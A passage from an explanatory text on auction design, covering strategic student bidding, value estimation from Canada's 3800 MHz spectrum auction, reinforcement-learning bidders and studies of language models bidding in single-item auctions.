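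Some of the students' bidding was strategic, and neither simulation includes this behavior. The two local bidders could beat the global bidder only together, so each had a reason to free-ride on the other. Many local bidders therefore bid on items that were worthless to them, which raised the prices the other local bidder faced. Such bids made up 37% of all local bids but only 8.6% from the eleventh round on. The bidders usually dropped these items in time, and only 3 of 572 winning local packages contained one. Bidding this way made a local bidder more likely to win, and it improved the allocation by stopping the two local bidders from waiting for each other.

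Other bidders held back, and about 7% of the auctions ended within ten rounds, usually with large profits for two or all three bidders. Ending early cut revenue by about half of the competitive level and efficiency by about ten points. Many of these auctions came from a single group, in which one student had said during training that bidders with low values might as well drop out early to help the others. A designer forecasting revenue should therefore not assume that everyone will bid straightforwardly.

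Kagel and colleagues did not simulate the separate auctions. With complements, the most important decision in that format is when to quit, and it depends on the prices a bidder expects, so two people with the same values and the same current prices can sensibly make different choices. Kagel and colleagues concluded that a useful simulation of that format would have to include price expectations, the same addition that improved bidding agents for complements.

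### Canada's 3800 MHz auction

Companies in a spectrum auction have advisers and far more at stake than students do, but they keep their values secret, so the models of the French and Australian auctions described earlier drew values at random. Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Revenue and Welfare*, instead estimated values from bids in Canada's 2023 auction of 3800 MHz licences, to study what would have happened if bidders could have paid less in return for building their networks sooner.

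The auction sold 4,099 licences across 172 areas. It was a clock auction with an activity rule, and the government has published every company's bids in every round. If companies bid straightforwardly, these bids reveal a lot about their values. For example, if a company asks for four blocks of spectrum in an area when the price is 10 and three when it is 12, the fourth block must be worth between 10 and 12 to it. The researchers combined many such comparisons and used linear programming to find the lowest values that fitted each company's bids as well as possible.

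To simplify the analysis, they also assumed that a company considers only the combinations of areas it actually bid on, though it may vary the number of blocks in each. They assumed that further blocks in the same area are worth no more than earlier ones, but that particular combinations of areas can have extra value. Finally, they assumed that a company never increases its demand in an area after reducing it. Real companies sometimes did, and the researchers removed those reversals from the data before estimating the values.

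They then reran the auction with straightforward bidders who had the estimated values, and repeated the exercise for Canada's 2021 auction of 3500 MHz licences.

| | 3800 MHz, actual | 3800 MHz, simulated | 3500 MHz, actual | 3500 MHz, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences sold | 4,099 | 4,088 | 14,066 | 14,077 |
| Revenue (C$ billion) | 2.03 | 1.90 | 8.83 | 7.92 |
| Rounds | 64 | 52 | 74 | 54 |
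| Main bidders whose final bundle matched exactly | – | 4 of 5 | – | 4 of 5 |

Revenue is too low in both simulations because the method picks the lowest plausible values. The company in the example would give up its fourth block just above 10, even if it would really have paid almost 12.

The close match in the allocations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose values to explain a set of bids and then checked whether those values reproduced the same auction. They acknowledge that this comes close to overfitting. The 3500 MHz simulation is not an independent test, because they estimated new values from that auction's own bids. Each simulated company could also choose only among combinations the real one bid on, which left little room for the results to differ. The exercise shows that straightforward bidding can summarise what these companies did, after some tidying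 of the data, but not that the rule would have predicted their bids in advance. Jalili Shani and colleagues also cite Beltrán's earlier analysis of a Canadian spectrum auction, which found that bidders often departed from straightforward bidding.

They use the rule anyway because they see no workable way to model such an auction from first principles. The number of possible strategies grows very rapidly with the number of areas and rounds, as in the strategy counts given earlier, and an auction may have several equilibria with different outcomes.

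In the proposed auction, each licence comes with a low, medium or high commitment to build. A company that chooses "high" must cover as many people within five years as the current rules require within twenty. The price of the high version rises only when demand for that version alone exceeds supply. The price of the low version rises when total demand for all versions exceeds supply, so faster building becomes relatively cheaper as the auction goes on.

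The researchers simulated this auction with five companies, under four sets of assumptions about building costs, and compared it with a standard auction among the same five. About a fifth of the licences went to companies that chose a medium or high commitment, and 3.3 million more people would have coverage within five years. Revenue fell by 16%, from C$1.46 billion to about C$1.23 billion. The paper's introduction describes this loss as smaller than the companies' extra building costs, but by the paper's own figures it was larger, at about C$234 million compared with about C$152 million.

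The simulated companies accept whatever prices the new rules produce. Real companies would study the rules for months and might find a way to exploit them. A straightforward simulation cannot show whether they could.

### When strategic bidders reverse the verdict

d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a rule change for which this matters. They used reinforcement learning, in which simulated bidders improve their strategies by playing the auction against each other many times.

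The rule concerns bidders who want to reduce their demand at the same time. Clock auctions often refuse reductions that would leave a licence unsold, so the auctioneer has to decide whose request to process first. Suppose four small licences and one large one are for sale, and two bidders are each asking for three small ones. Each now wants to give up two small licences and take the large one. Demand for small licences is six and supply is four, so the auctioneer can accept only two of the four reductions.

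Under the first rule, the auctioneer picks a bidder at random and processes its whole request. That bidder switches to the large licence, and the other keeps three small ones. Under the second rule, the auctioneer processes individual licences in random order. With probability two thirds, each bidder then gives up one small licence. The activity rule counts a small licence as 60% of a large one, so neither frees enough eligibility to bid for the large licence, which goes unsold.

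Straightforward bidders fall into this trap because they ignore how the auctioneer will process their requests. The learned strategies avoid it. In the equilibria the researchers found under the second rule, bidders never tried to switch at the same time. In many cases they kept competing for longer instead, which raised prices.

| Simulated bidders | Rule with longer auctions | Rule with higher revenue | Rule with higher total value |
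|---|---|---|---|
| Two straightforward bidders | no difference | whole requests | whole requests |
| Two bidders with learned strategies | single licences | single licences | whole requests |
| Three bidders with learned strategies | whole requests | whole requests | whole requests |

A seller who relied on straightforward bidders would have chosen the wrong rule for raising revenue from two strategic bidders. The comparison of total value, however, came out the same in all three rows. The second row describes what can happen when each bidder has at least three possible sets of values. Some auctions had several equilibria, and the difference between the rules disappeared when bidders knew each other's values exactly.

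The evidence for two bidders is strong within its narrow setting. In 904 of 1,000 training runs, the researchers confirmed that neither bidder could gain by using any other strategy in the simulated auction, which is a stricter test than comparing a short list of rules. But the auction had only five licences and started partway through the bidding. Adding one more bidder and one more small licence made many results take too long to check, and it reversed the finding on revenue again. d'Eon and colleagues suggest that a third bidder can keep competition going after a switch.

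A national auction is far too large for this method, but a designer can simulate the full auction with straightforward bidders and use learned strategies to test the new rule in a miniature version. A first check that takes less computation is to measure how much one bidder could gain by departing from the straightforward rule under each format. If the gain is much larger under one format, the simulated comparison is unreliable.

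### Language models as bidders

A company may also hand its bidding to a language model, which receives the auction's rules and the company's values as text. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested how closely such models follow the simple rule when a single item is for sale. Three copies of a model competed, each with a random value between $0 and $49 for the item. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. In the clock version, the price rose in steps of 50 cents and each model chose whether to stay in or leave. Honest bidding is the best strategy in both versions, and in the clock version it is the same as straightforward bidding.

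The main test used four older models. In the basic sealed-bid version, each model placed 150 bids across 50 auctions. The table shows how far bids were from values on average. Negative numbers mean the bids were too low.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

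Every model bid closer to its value in the clock version. In the sealed-bid version, the models often wrote that they were bidding a little below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but here it only reduces the chance of winning. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

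When the prompt explained what would happen after a winning bid and after a losing one, the average size of the models' errors fell from $3.20 to $1.29. Asking the models to think about what their rivals would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. When a prompt told them to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of explanations that mentioned worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly improved. In the clock version, Claude 3.5 Haiku left at about the right price whether or not it had stated the rule for when to leave.

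More recent models made almost no errors under the standard instructions. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a combined average error of 3 cents. Zhu and colleagues also described the same sealed-bid auction differently, telling bidders that the other bids set a "price to win". With this wording, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 12 cents to $2.24. Claude Sonnet 5 often calculated the correct bid for a different auction, in which winners pay what they bid. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

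### Language models in place of people

If language models make the same mistakes as people, they could replace some laboratory experiments. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared five models with people in seven kinds of single-item auction. They ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o for under $400, plus others with the remaining four models. Published experiments rarely include individual bids, so they reconstructed likely human bids from reported averages and error rates.

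The score is the average distance between actual bids and the bids theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. If theory recommends $25 on average and bidders are off by $2.50 on average, the score is 10%. For people whose values were private and independent, the score was about 25% when winners paid their own bids and 6% when they paid the second-highest bid.

The models' errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small model Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bid too much, although it bid slightly too little on average in the other study, which used different prompts.

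The models were better at showing which formats people find harder. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all made larger errors when winners paid their own bids than when winners paid the second-highest bid. Clock auctions reduced errors wherever there was enough data. GPT-4o's ranking of five formats by difficulty agreed with the human ranking about as well as one that put eight of the ten pairs in the same order. GPT-4o also tended to bid late when the closing time was fixed, as people do on eBay. With a fixed closing time, 63% of decisive bids came in the last period, compared with 7% when late bids extended the auction.

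GPT-5-mini was a poor substitute for people because it made too few mistakes to show which formats are difficult. Llama-3-8B made large mistakes, but ranked the formats in the opposite order. Shah and colleagues conclude that a panel of models can help screen formats if somebody first checks it against human results. It should not be used to predict how far or in which direction people will depart from theory. As models improve, the simple rule may describe their bidding more accurately, and their bidding may become less like people's.

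In a smaller test, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) ran 30 single-item auctions with each of two models, under rules that make honest bidding optimal. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so only once in 30 auctions, though it usually came close. In every auction, the item still went to the bidder who valued it most, so a good allocation does not prove that the agents bid as instructed.

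All of these experiments sold one item at a time. A bidder for several items must also find the best set at current prices, keep track of what it is already winning, and avoid being left with part of a bundle. It may also notice that asking for less would keep prices down. Bidding accurately for one item is little evidence that a bidder would do any of this. Albayaydh and Zhao mention a broader 2026 benchmark called Cattle Trade, which combines auctions with bargaining and bluffing over 50 to 60 turns, but its scores would not isolate how well a model bids in simultaneous auctions.

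### Coding the rule or checking a model's bids

If the owner can state what the items are worth, it is better to program the rule directly. Straightforward bidding takes four steps, and a program makes the same bids given the same prices and values, however the auction's instructions are worded. A language model can still help beforehand, for instance by turning the owner's description of a project into a table of values for the owner to correct.

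If a language model does place the bids, a separate program should compute the bids the rule would have made with the same values and price quotes. In the earlier run with three buyers, buyer A at one point could gain 3 by bidding 7 on good 1, or 5 by bidding 2 on good 2. If a model in A's position bids on good 1, the log should record that it gave up 2 at current prices. The check should be based on the model's bids, not its reasons for them, since explanations can improve while the bids stay the same.

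Albayaydh and Zhao built a program that checks each message between agents before it reaches the other side. In their bargaining tests, it made outcomes more consistent with both models. Their checks concern the rules of the negotiation, but a bid can obey every auction rule and still be a bad one. A bidding agent therefore also needs a check against its owner's values and loss limits.

Blocking every departure from the rule would make the language model pointless, because the checking program could place the bids itself. A model is worth using only if some of its departures are improvements, such as asking for fewer items to keep prices down. The owner can block any bid that could cause a loss beyond a set limit, allow other departures, and record them all. The owner can then estimate whether those departures made money by replaying the auctions in simulation with the simple rule in the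 model's place. Before real money is at stake, the owner should also run the same auctions with several different descriptions of the rules, since a single change of wording misled Claude Sonnet 5.
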